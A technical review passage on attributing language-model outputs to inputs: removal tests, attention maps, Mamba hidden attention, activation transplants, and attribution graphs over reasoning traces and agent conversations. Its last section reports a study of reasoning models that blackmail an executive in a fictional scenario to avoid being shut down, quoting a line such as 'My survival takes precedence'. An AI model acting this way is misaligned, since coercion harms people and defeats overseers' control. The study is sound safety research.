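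$$E(\tilde x, y_T) - E(x-\tilde x, y_T) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $x-\tilde x$ is the rest of the prompt, and $m$ contains the network's selection weights. The selected sentences should fit the response well and the others badly, and the last term keeps the selection small. After training, generating an explanation takes one run of the second network and no calls to the original model.

These scores don't measure the effect of removing an input, and Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational rather than causal. If questions about Lisbon usually lead to answers that mention Portugal, the substitute model can learn this association and select "Lisbon" even when the original model got "Portugal" from another sentence. Researchers should remove the selected sentences and query the original model again before relying on such a selection.

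### Facts the model already knew

A language model can also answer from knowledge stored in its weights during training. If the context contains "Paris is the capital of France" and the model names Paris as the capital, removing that sentence hardly changes the probability of the answer. The information is again redundant, but the second copy is in the weights, so editing the prompt can't remove it.

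Trinh and colleagues tested this by controlling which texts a model had been trained on. They fine-tuned language models on a collection of cybersecurity texts and compared them with the original versions on 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each context combined three passages from the training texts with three from a collection that the fine-tuned models had not been trained on. The researchers tested ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods on three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters.

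After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite and AttriBoT shifted towards lower values, as expected if the model no longer needed some of the passages. Agreement between the original and fine-tuned models' rankings of the passages was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. The measure gives most weight to the top ranks, and two unrelated rankings of six passages would average about 0.3, so the lowest agreement was close to chance. Fine-tuning changes more than a model's knowledge, so a comparison with a model fine-tuned on unrelated text would show how much the rankings change without relevant new facts.

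Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the training texts. Their best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing, and changing the score threshold didn't help. But the labels only record where a passage came from, not whether the model used it. A passage from the training texts may have contributed nothing to the answer, and one from the other collection may have repeated something the model had already learned.

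Whether the changed scores are errors depends on what someone wants to learn from them. Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage supporting the answer should keep its score when the model also learns the fact from training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues disagree, arguing that the context should get no credit when the model answers from its own knowledge. A score near zero is correct for someone who wants to know what would happen without the passage, but it doesn't show that the passage is irrelevant or can't serve as evidence for the answer.

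A low score therefore supports only the claim that this model, given the rest of this prompt, would have been about as likely to give the same response without the passage. A high score shows that the passage made the response more likely, but not that the passage supports what the response claims. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a sentence the model misread can also get a high score, because it caused the mistake.

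Two further runs can help explain a low score. Removing the whole context shows whether the model can give the answer from what it learned in training. Replacing the fact with a false one tests whether the model uses the fact in the context. For example, if the context says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, removing that sentence may change nothing. The next test is to change the year to 1899. If the model then answers 1899, it takes the year from the context when the context gives one. If it still answers 1889, it may have ignored the sentence, or it may have processed the sentence but relied more on what it learned in training.

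## Attention maps and interventions on the carried state

A removal test needs at least one extra run of the model for every input it scores. A softmax-attention layer computes a weight for every past token during an ordinary run, so plotting these weights as an attention map takes almost no extra computation. The weights on the stored values are positive and sum to one, but they are not necessarily shares of influence on the prediction. If a model puts a weight of 0.7 on "superb" and predicts that a review is positive, "superb" may not account for 70% of the prediction, because the value stored at "superb" may contain information about other words, and the rest of the network may not use this layer's output.

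### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on text models, mainly LSTMs that read in both directions. These models predict from a weighted average of their hidden states:

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight of word $t$, and $\theta$ contains the weights of the output layer. Jain and Wallace argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance, and different attention weights should lead to different predictions.

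The first test compared attention with gradients using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset. At 0.4, the two measures agree on which of two random words matters more 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Correlations with leave-one-out scores were similarly low. In a simpler model, where each $h_t$ depends only on word $t$, the correlation with gradients was higher, between 0.48 and 0.84.

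For the second test, they shuffled the attention weights of a trained model or searched for very different weights that left the prediction nearly unchanged. On one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". Other weights highlighted "was" instead, and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed this prediction by a median of only 0.006.

Both results would make sense if the LSTM mixes information from different words. The hidden state at "was" can already contain the sentiment of the whole review. If $\theta\cdot h_t$ is −4.6 at every word, any set of weights that sums to one gives a prediction of 0.01. The weights then show which hidden states the model used, but not which words the information came from.

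The film review may also understate the importance of attention, because changes in the logit barely move a probability that is near zero. An increase from 0.010 to 0.016 raises the logit by about 0.5, and a decrease from 0.010 to 0.004 lowers it by about 0.9.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, questioned what the two tests can prove. The first assumes that a valid explanation must agree with gradients and leave-one-out scores, and the second assumes that only one valid explanation can exist. They also point out that Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights separately for each text. A trained model has to produce the weights for every text from one set of parameters, so the search doesn't show that a model could have learned to attend to "was" throughout. They propose testing attention weights further by using them in a simple feed-forward network.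 If that network processes each word separately, the weights can help it only by picking out useful words.

Redundant inputs support their objection to the second test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, a 2023 review, illustrates the alternative weights with a text in which John and Sandra both travel to the garden. A model that has to answer "garden" can read the word from either sentence, so two quite different maps can each highlight enough evidence for the answer. But Jain and Wallace's practical warning still applies, because someone who sees only one map can't tell that the other sentence would have been enough.

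Whether an attention map helps the people who use it is a separate question from whether it matches the model's computation. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether attention helped people trust and rely on a model appropriately, using only tasks where attention correlates well with other importance measures. They concluded that attention couldn't serve as an explanation even in those tasks.

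### Correcting for earlier layers and for values

Two repairs address the mixing of tokens and the content of the values. Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout, from 2020, follows the weights back through all the layers. In the form that Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) give in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, it averages the attention matrices of each layer, adds the identity matrix $I$, and multiplies the results:

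$$\rho = \hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}, \qquad \hat A^{(l)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(l,h)}$$

Here $H$ is the number of attention heads, which are separate attention computations within a layer. The identity matrix represents the skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output.

Suppose a model reads "river bank", and its second layer puts a weight of 0.9 on "bank" and 0.1 on "river". In the first layer, the entry for "bank" takes 0.6 of its content from "river". If we ignore skip connections, rollout gives "river" $0.9\cdot0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64$ and "bank" 0.36, which reverses the order in the top layer's map. However, rollout treats every head as equally important and gives the same map for the logit of "water" as for the logit of "money".

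The other repair takes the values into account. A weight of 0.8 on a comma matters little if the comma's value vector is close to zero. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore proposed in 2020 to score the vector that a token adds to the output. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, write this vector as

$$T_t(x_s) = \sum_h a^h_{ts}\,W_o^h W_v^h\,\bar x_s$$

plus $x_t$ itself when $s = t$. Here $\bar x_s$ is the normalised input, $W_v^h$ turns it into a value, and $W_o^h$ maps that value back to the layer's output. If the comma's transformed value has a length of 0.1 and that of "superb" has a length of 2, a weight of 0.8 on the comma gives a score of 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on "superb" gives 0.4.

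Length ignores direction, so a large contribution that pushes against the final output also scores highly. A later method called ALTI instead measures how much of the output $y_t$ a contribution accounts for:

$$C_{ts} \propto \big[\lVert y_t\rVert_1 - \lVert y_t - T_t(x_s)\rVert_1\big]_+$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ sums absolute values, and the brackets replace negative results with zero. If the output is (3, 1) and two tokens contribute (4, 0) and (−1, 1), the first token scores $4 - 2 = 2$ and the second scores $4 - 4 = 0$. Another version, ALTI-Logit, measures each contribution along the direction of the chosen output token, which gives signed scores for one logit.

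All these methods take the attention weights as given. Like relevance propagation with constant weights, they therefore assign no credit to the word in a question that makes the layer attend to the right entry.

### The hidden attention of Mamba

Mamba computes no attention weights, but the earlier formula for its output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Ali and colleagues arrange the weights of that sum into a matching map. Mamba processes each entry of its input vector, called a channel, in a separate recurrence, so for one channel $x_t$ is a single number. For three tokens, the outputs are one matrix times the inputs:

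$$\begin{bmatrix}y_1\\y_2\\y_3\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}C_1B_1&0&0\\C_2A_2B_1&C_2B_2&0\\C_3A_3A_2B_1&C_3A_3B_2&C_3B_3\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}x_1\\x_2\\x_3\end{bmatrix}$$

The entry in row $t$ and column $s$ is the weight from token $s$ to token $t$. Entries with $s > t$ are zero because a later token can't affect an earlier output.

Mamba computes its coefficients from a step size $\Delta_t$, which depends on the input. With $A_k = \exp(\Delta_k A)$ and $B_s = \Delta_s b_s$, the weight becomes

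$$w_{ts} = C_t\,\exp\Big(A\sum_{k=s+1}^{t}\Delta_k\Big)\,\Delta_s b_s$$

Here $C_t$ acts like a query and $\Delta_s b_s$ like a key. The middle factor has no counterpart in softmax attention. The entries of $A$ are negative, so every token between $s$ and $t$ reduces the weight, and one with a large step size reduces it a lot.

Suppose a state has one entry, with $A = -1$ and $b_s$ and $C_t$ always equal to 1. If three tokens each have a step size of 0.1, their weights in the third output are 0.082, 0.090 and 0.1. If the third token's step size rises to 2, the weights become 0.012, 0.014 and 2. The map shows the third token's large weight and the others' small weights, but it doesn't show that the third token reduced the others. The word "but" caused the same problem in "terrible but superb".

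Unlike softmax weights, Mamba's attention weights can be negative and needn't sum to one. Mamba also has far more attention matrices. Ali and colleagues compare a small image version of Mamba, with 384 channels per layer, to a transformer with three heads. Each channel's attention matrix is itself the sum of one matrix for every entry of the channel's state.

"The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models" averages the attention matrices over channels and applies rollout to get a single map. It reports that these maps do about as well on explanation benchmarks as attention maps from transformers of similar size. But if one channel gives a token a weight of 0.5 and another gives it −0.5, the average is zero even though both channels used the token. The matrices also leave out the short convolution before the state update and the output gate after it. A second method from the same paper, Mamba-Attribution,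 uses gradients taken after the gate to make the map specific to one class.

Researchers already use these maps to explain predictions. In *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA*, Shirali and Narasimhan (2025) average hidden attention over heads and layers to identify which parts of a protein surface a Mamba model uses. This assumes that a large weight means a large effect, which Jain and Wallace had questioned for ordinary attention.

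### Splitting contributions by token

Pitorro and Treviso's method, LATIM, extends the value correction to Mamba and includes the parts that hidden attention leaves out. Their calculation follows token $s$ through one Mamba block:

1. The short convolution mixes each token with a few earlier ones, so token $s$ affects several positions. LATIM separates out its contribution at each position $r$ and applies the SiLU activation to that contribution alone. The result is $\varphi_{r\leftarrow s}$.
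2. The hidden attention weights $M_{tr}$ carry these contributions to position $t$, which gives $v_{t\leftarrow s} = \sum_r M_{tr}\,\varphi_{r\leftarrow s}$.
3. The output gate $Z_t$ scales the result, and the block's output matrix transforms it into $T_t(x_s) = W_o^\top(Z_t\odot v_{t\leftarrow s})$.

LATIM then converts this vector into a score using the vector's length, ALTI or ALTI-Logit. For Mamba-2, it also treats the scale of the extra normalisation layer as fixed.

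The first step is only approximate, because the SiLU of a sum isn't the sum of the SiLUs. For two contributions of 1, the separate SiLUs add up to 1.46, while the correct value is 1.76. The error is worse when contributions cancel. For contributions of 2 and −2, the separate SiLUs add up to 1.52, but the convolution's output is 0, so the correct value is also 0.

In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, Pitorro and Treviso found that the difference between the real and reconstructed outputs averaged 0.21 in the first third of the layers and 0.57 in the last third. Removing this SiLU and continuing to train the model brought the error to zero, with almost no change in translation quality (83.3 against 83.4 on COMET). However, the scores then explain the changed model, not the original.

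The first test of LATIM used small models that had to copy a string of 50 tokens. A good map should link each copied token to its source. The second test used larger models fine-tuned to translate, and compared their maps with reference pairs of German and English words. The table gives average precision for copying, where higher is better, and alignment error rate for the 130-million-parameter translation models, where lower is better.

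| Method | Copying, Mamba-1 | Copying, Mamba-2 | Translation, Mamba-1 | Translation, Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | – | 0.50 | – |
| LATIM, length | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| LATIM, ALTI | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| LATIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

LATIM clearly improves on hidden attention, but its comparison with MambaLRP, the relevance method described earlier, is closer than it looks. For translation, LATIM's length and ALTI scores, like those for hidden attention and Mamba-Attribution, come from the best single layer. Someone without reference alignments wouldn't know which layer to choose. MambaLRP and ALTI-Logit combine all the layers, and MambaLRP is clearly the better of the two. The copying test also gives credit for links to the tokens on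 either side of the correct one, which Pitorro and Treviso justify by the patterns in their maps.

To test retrieval, they gave pre-trained Mamba-2 models texts with one, two or four numbers, each labelled with a name, and asked for one of them. With one number in 1,024 tokens of text, accuracy was above 99%. With two, it was between 58% and 68%, not much better than choosing one at random. In one failure, LATIM highlighted both the correct number and the wrong one the model gave, while hidden attention highlighted words like "mentioned". The model had apparently read both numbers but failed to match the right one to the name.

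Accuracy was higher when the requested number came first. The 370-million-parameter model found it 65% of the time when it came first and 47% when it came second. The paper's main text states the reverse, but its appendix and the numbers there both show higher accuracy for the first number. Decay alone can't explain this pattern, because it would favour the more recent number.

In the last test, the models had to find the three most frequent words in a text. LATIM's scores for a repeated word fell sharply after its first few occurrences. Pitorro and Treviso suggest that this is why the models miscount. Removing the later occurrences and rerunning the models would show whether those occurrences affect the answer.

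### Controllability scores

Control theory asks how strongly an input can steer a system's state. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *X-VMamba*, apply this idea to image models. They first considered the effect of each input on the final state, but the repeated multiplication by $A_t$ gave almost all the influence to the latest inputs. They therefore add up the sizes of an input's effects on its own output and every later one:

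$$I(s) = \sum_{t=s}^{T}\big\lVert C_t\,A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{s+1}\,B_s\big\rVert$$

The calculation takes one forward pass and one pass back through the recorded coefficients, without gradients. The sum makes sense for the image models because they average the outputs at all positions before classifying.

Their follow-up, *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (2025), applies the score to three Mamba language models. The score adds up a token's effects on all outputs from its own position onward, so it doesn't explain why the model predicted a certain word. Suppose a state keeps 90% of its value at each step, and all ten tokens write and read with a strength of 1. The first token's influence on the last output is 0.39 and the last token's is 1, but their controllability scores are 6.5 and 1. The order reverses because earlier tokens have more outputs to affect.

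This may explain why prompt tokens scored higher than generated ones in all three models. Mabrok and Zafari take the difference as a sign that the prompt drives the output. Scores were also 6 to 11 times as high in the last third of the layers as in the first. But they didn't compare the scores with the effects of removing tokens, so it is unclear whether a high-scoring token matters more to any particular prediction.

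### Changing the model's internal activations

An attention map shows how information could reach a prediction. To test whether the prediction depends on that information, researchers intervene on the activations during a run. Removal sets a component's output to zero to test whether the model can work without it. A transplant replaces an activation or state in one run, the host, with the one recorded in another, the donor. If part of the answer changes to match the donor's, the transplanted activation or state is enough to determine that part.

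The advantage of a transplant is that the model produced the activation on a real input, whereas it may never produce a vector of zeros. The combination of host and donor can still be unusual, so the two inputs should differ only in the property being tested.

Interventions on recurrent language models began with factual recall. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) and Endy and colleagues (2025) located where Mamba recalls facts, according to Zeng and colleagues. Sen Sharma's group also studied how to edit those facts, and Endy's group knocked out parts of the model to trace the flow of factual information. Such facts come from the model's weights. Zeng and colleagues' preprint, *Who Asks, Who Answers*, instead examines how hybrid models find information in the prompt, and it gives the most detailed account so far of what the recurrent layers contribute.

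In each prompt, the researchers give the model a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and ask for the value of one key. They also supply the start of the reply, so the next token should be the value. In Qwen3.5-9B, their main example, they call each group of three Gated DeltaNet layers between softmax layers a block.

They first located the retrieval by removing the upper layers and reading a prediction from the layers that remained. The model did no better than chance until they kept layer 19, a softmax layer they call the reader. Accuracy then rose from 0 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 is the full model's accuracy. The block just before the reader, layers 16 to 18, also has a special role, and they call it the Address block.

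Removing the Address block left accuracy at 1.00, but the reader's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, and the logit gap between the right value and another value fell from 23.8 to 11.6. Accuracy didn't change because, at a gap of 11.6, the right value is still about 100,000 times as likely as the other.

For the transplant, they used pairs of prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. They replaced the Address block's output at the last position with its output on the other prompt. The model then answered the other prompt's question for 99% of the pairs, and the reader's attention moved to the corresponding entry. Transplanting any other block's output changed none of the answers.

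### How the recurrent state directs the reader

The Address block could influence the reader through its query or through the keys of the dictionary entries. Zeng and colleagues tested these separately by combining queries and keys from runs with and without the block. When only the query came from a run without the block, the reader put the most weight on the right entry in about half of the prompts. When only the keys came from such a run, it did so in every prompt. The block therefore influences the reader mainly through the query.

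They next tested where the block gets this information. They ran both prompts up to the second-last token, copied the donor's recurrent states in layers 16 to 18 into the host, and let the host process its own last token. This changed the answer to the donor's in 99% of the pairs. Replacing the block's input at the last position while keeping the host's state had no effect. The state had therefore carried the requested key from the question to the end of the prompt.

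This kind of test is needed for the phone number hidden in a Gated DeltaNet matrix. In these experiments, though, both prompts contained the same dictionary. The result therefore shows that the state carried information about which key the question asked for, but not whether it also held any of the values.

An attention map of layer 19 would have shown a weight of 0.83 on the right entry, correctly locating the source of the answer. It would not have shown that a recurrent state selected that entry, because the map doesn't include the query. Someone who saw the weight fall to 0.06 after the removal would have expected the answer to change.

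Granite 4.0-7B shows the opposite mismatch. It has two readers, each with its own Address block. Transplanting the first block moved 0.80 of the first reader's attention to the donor's entry, but changed the answer in only 3% to 6% of the pairs, because the second reader still retrieved the host's entry. Transplanting both blocks changed 90% to 100% of the answers, depending on the prompt format. These results address the 2019 dispute more concretely than shuffled weights could. They show that a layer can attend strongly to an entry that doesn't determine the answer, so researchers need to test its attention together with that of the other layers.

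### Why removal gave a different answer

Removing the Address block understated its role because later recurrent layers in Qwen3.5-9B also carry a weaker signal of which key the question asked for. When the block is present, its stronger signal determines what all the readers retrieve. Without it, softmax layers 23 and 27 can still find the answer using the weaker signal.

Across six Qwen3.5 models, averaged over three prompt formats, the two tests often disagree:

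| Model | Accuracy without Address blocks | Answers changed by transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The two smallest models have little backup. In the two largest, no single block can redirect the answer, so the researchers had to transplant several together. The last model, a mixture of experts, depends on its Address blocks much more than the 27B model does, so size alone doesn't determine the amount of backup. Backup also varies with the prompt format. Without the block, the 9B model's accuracy was 1.00 in two formats but 0.76 in the third, where each entry gives the value before the key.

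Removal can also make a component look more specific to a task than it is. Removing the first block of Qwen3.5-9B reduced retrieval accuracy to 0.01, but it also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) from 10.6 to over 1,000. When the researchers instead replaced the block with a simple linear function applied to each token separately, retrieval accuracy returned to 1.00. The retrieval task therefore only required the block to pass on each token's identity.

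Results also depend on the size of the intervention. In the 9B model, transplanting any one of the Address block's three layers changed no answers, but transplanting all three together changed nearly all of them. Someone who tested only single layers would have wrongly concluded that none of them had a role.

Zeng and colleagues also replaced the Address block in Granite 4.0-1B, which uses Mamba-2, with the one from Qwen3.5-0.8B, and fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' activations. Accuracy was 0.92, compared with 0.01 when they removed Granite's block without replacing it. Replacing the block with a linear function gave only 0.24, so the maps alone don't explain the success. Moving Granite 4.0-7B's blocks into Qwen3.5-9B worked less well. Accuracy was 0.46 when measured at the first reader to exclude the backup, compared with 0.35 without any block and 0.75 in the unchanged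 model.

These experiments use an unusually simple task. Every dictionary has eight entries, every key and value is a single token from a short list, and each format has only 100 prompts. Matched prompts have the same length, so each position in the donor corresponds to one in the host. A question about an ordinary document may paraphrase the relevant passage or require several facts at once, and a second document that differs in only one respect is harder to find. The Address block may work the same way on ordinary documents, but the preprint doesn't test this.

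## Tracing influence through text the model has written itself

The earlier inputs discussed so far have mostly come from outside the model. A language model that reasons in writing also reads its own output, because every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. An agent, a model that calls tools such as a booking system and acts on the results, may read dozens of its own earlier messages. The prompt can then affect the agent's answer almost entirely through text the agent wrote in between.

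Suppose a prompt contains three facts and asks how much the good eggs earn:

- P1: A tray holds 4 rows of 6 eggs.
- P2: Three of the eggs have cracks.
- P3: Each good egg sells for 2 coins.

The model answers in three steps:

- G1: There are 4 × 6 = 24 eggs.
- G2: That leaves 24 − 3 = 21 good eggs.
- G3: They sell for 21 × 2 = 42 coins.

If we remove only P1, the model can still read "21" in G2, so the probability of G3 hardly changes. P1 and P2 both score close to zero, although the model needed both to get to 42. Only P3 gets a high score. Scoring the whole response, as ContextCite can, would give P1 some credit because G1 becomes unlikely without it. But that score combines all three steps, and in a long response it also credits prompt sentences that only influenced a digression.

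P1 and P2 have mediated effects on the answer, like Monday's river level in the earlier example. But here the model wrote the intervening text itself, so we can explain each step with the same methods we use to explain the answer.

### Combining scores along paths

Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, which they present in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), links these explanations in a graph:

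1. Score each generated sentence against every sentence before it, including generated ones, using any attribution method.
2. Set negative scores to zero, then scale the scores so that each generated sentence's sources have weights that sum to one.
3. Multiply the weights along every path from the output back to a prompt sentence, and add up the paths.

If $A_{ij}$ is the weight of sentence $j$ as a source of sentence $i$, then $A^2$ contains the paths with two links, $A^3$ those with three, and so on. The total influence is

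$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

The sum ends after finitely many terms because every link points to an earlier sentence.

In the egg problem, suppose G1 gets all its weight from P1, G2 gets 0.6 from G1 and 0.4 from P2, and G3 gets 0.7 from G2 and 0.3 from P3. Tracing the answer back then gives P1 a share of $0.7\cdot0.6\cdot1 = 0.42$, P2 a share of $0.7\cdot0.4 = 0.28$, and P3 a share of 0.3. The paper's matrix formula gives these shares. Its formula for explaining a single sentence, taken literally, includes only paths with one or two links, so it would wrongly give P1 a share of zero.

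Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with summing the direct scores, using five scoring methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE had better coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons. For example, when sentences were scored by removing them, CAGE raised coverage on Qwen 3 4B from 0.19 to 0.44.

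Coverage is a weak measure, though, because a method can score well by spreading credit evenly. In the paper's example, where relevant and irrelevant sentences alternate, a method that gave every sentence the same score would get perfect coverage, since each relevant sentence would receive at least half its expected share.

The deletion tests are better evidence. They replace the highest-ranked prompt sentences one after another and track how fast the probability of the original output falls. CAGE did better than direct scores in all 120 comparisons, which covered maths problems, questions that require combining several facts, and listing facts from the prompt. The average improvement was 11% to 16%, depending on the set of tests, but some differences were tiny, such as 0.232 against 0.235.

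The scaling in step 2 keeps the totals from growing without limit, but it also hides how strongly a sentence depends on its sources. A filler sentence like "Okay, let's see" may depend only slightly on anything before it, yet the weights of its sources still add up to one. Setting negative scores to zero also loses information. If the model writes "Wait, that can't be right" and then repeats its first answer, the objection made the repetition less likely, but the graph has no link between them. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping negative scores, but found that the scores changed sign repeatedly along the paths and cancelled the credit of important prompt sentences.

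### Following an agent's claim back through the conversation

In conversations with tools, the original source can be much further back. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The agent had worked this out four turns earlier from the customer's health problem and an insurance field in the booking record. It had found that record using a user ID the customer gave near the start. But when the researchers scored the claim directly against the whole conversation, the highest-scoring turn was the one just before it, a cancellation notice that doesn't mention insurance. They call this failure provenance collapse.

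Tokengeist repeats the attribution for each turn it finds:

1. Score every earlier sentence for its influence on the claim, and give each turn the score of its best sentence.
2. Keep the three turns with the highest scores.
3. Stop at any turn from the user or the system prompt. From a tool result, go to the assistant turn that called the tool. For an assistant turn, return to step 1 and explain that turn.
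4. At the end, drop any link that scores less than 85% of the strongest link from the same turn.

The search goes at most eight levels deep by default. Unlike CAGE, Tokengeist doesn't multiply scores along paths, so it shows which turns depend on which but doesn't divide the credit among them. It also explains each intermediate turn as a whole, so if the turn about the insurance had also offered a seat upgrade, the sources of that offer could appear in the graph for the refund.

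Tang and colleagues built a test set, MTCABench, with 3,970 claims from 685 conversations in two existing collections, ConFETTI and TauBench. Each claim has a reference graph of the turns it depends on, with paths of up to 17 links. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B with average attention weights as the scores. F1 combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of correct items that the method reports. Source recall is the percentage of original sources that the method finds.

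| Data | Method | Links, F1 | Turns, F1 | Source recall | Text within turns, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFETTI | Direct | 39.5 | 43.9 | 34.6 | 12.6 |
| ConFETTI | Tokengeist | 73.0 | 82.7 | 94.1 | 48.2 |
| TauBench | Direct | 20.6 | 23.8 | 16.0 | 5.2 |
| TauBench | Tokengeist | 55.0 | 70.6 | 88.5 | 35.8 |

Part of this gap comes from how the comparison was set up. The direct method reports at most three turns, all linked straight to the claim, so it can't find links further back. Letting it report as many turns as Tokengeist does would be fairer. The fixed step from a tool result to the tool call also accounts for a third to a half of the improvement in links. But on TauBench that step alone raised source recall by at most 4 points, while the full method raised it by 33 to 71 points, depending on the model and scoring method.

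The reference graphs may not show what influenced the model. GPT models produced them by reading the conversations, and people checked only a small part of them. GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant's side of the TauBench conversations, but the attention weights come from smaller models that read the finished text. Even a method that only compares the meaning of sentences, without looking inside any model, reached a source recall of 76.5% on TauBench when it searched recursively. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether a method finds where the information in a claim appeared earlier. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with these graphs doesn't show agreement with the model's internal causes.

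They also had two of the models regenerate the assistant turns, so that each model explained text it had written itself. Recursion again helped. With Llama-3.1-8B on TauBench, it raised source recall from 31.3% to 89.3%, although this test could include only the 398 claims whose supporting turns remained after the rewriting.

### Letting the model write again

CAGE and Tokengeist keep the transcript fixed. But if P1 had been missing, the model would not have written "24" and might have asked how many eggs there were. Resampling captures such changes by cutting the text at a chosen sentence and having the model continue from there many times.

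Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for 20 reasoning traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. The traces covered ten difficult maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence $S_i$, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, where the model wrote some other sentence $T_i$ instead. The importance of the sentence is the difference between the two distributions of final answers:

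$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the final answer when the trace keeps $S_i$, and $A'$ is the answer when it doesn't. The condition $T_i\not\approx S_i$ excludes continuations in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one, because those don't show what happens without the old sentence's content.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In sentence 13 it started to convert the number to decimal, and it eventually reached the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a steep rise in accuracy at sentence 13. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, did not detect this rise because the model had switched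 to a better approach but had not yet done the calculation.

Across the 20 traces, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had more influence on the answer than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. Results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B were similar. Calculations have less influence by this measure because a model that already has a plan will usually do the same calculation in other words.

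Individual scores are noisy. With 100 continuations and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two positions is about 7. A sentence therefore has to change accuracy by roughly 14 points, or two standard errors, to be distinguishable from noise. The error is larger if few of the replacement sentences differ in meaning from the original.

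Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including its effect through everything the model writes afterwards. To isolate the direct effect, Bogdan and colleagues also kept the text fixed, blocked all attention to one sentence, and measured how the predictions for later tokens changed. The average correlation between the two measures was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences less than five apart. Some disagreement is expected between a total and a direct effect, but the correlation is too low for attention blocking to replace resampling, even though it takes less compute. In a hybrid model, blocking attention would also leave the recurrent layers carrying information from the blocked sentence.

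### Why deleted sentences come back

If we delete G1 from the egg problem and let the model continue, it will probably write "4 × 6 = 24" again, because the prompt that led to the sentence is still there and solving the problem still requires the number. The answer stays at 42, so G1 appears to have no influence, although we never tested what the model would answer without that sentence.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore repeat the deletion. Whenever a similar sentence appears later in the new text, they resample from that point until the idea no longer returns. The number of rounds this takes is the sentence's resilience. They then calculate the sentence's importance using only continuations in which nothing similar appears after the cut.

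They applied this to four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where an AI agent reads company emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four rounds of deletion, sooner than any other kind of sentence. Their absence hardly changed the outcome, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences had more influence, although all kinds of sentences had looked about equally important with a single deletion.

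The high scores for planning sentences may partly come from how the continuations were selected. A continuation that never mentions threatening the executive is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever role the deleted sentence played. The result for self-preservation doesn't have this problem, because the model can threaten someone without writing that it wants to survive. But it shows only that these written statements had little effect, since the model could still have acted on the shutdown announcement in the prompt without mentioning it.

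Replacing a sentence with a handwritten one can also mislead. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten doubts or ethical objections barely changed how often the model resorted to blackmail. Resampled sentences with a similar meaning, which the model itself had generated at that point, had larger effects and in some cases prevented blackmail completely. Macar and colleagues suggest that the model ignores or corrects text it would not have written. In maths problems, however, handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan in 65% of cases, compared with 55% for resampled ones.

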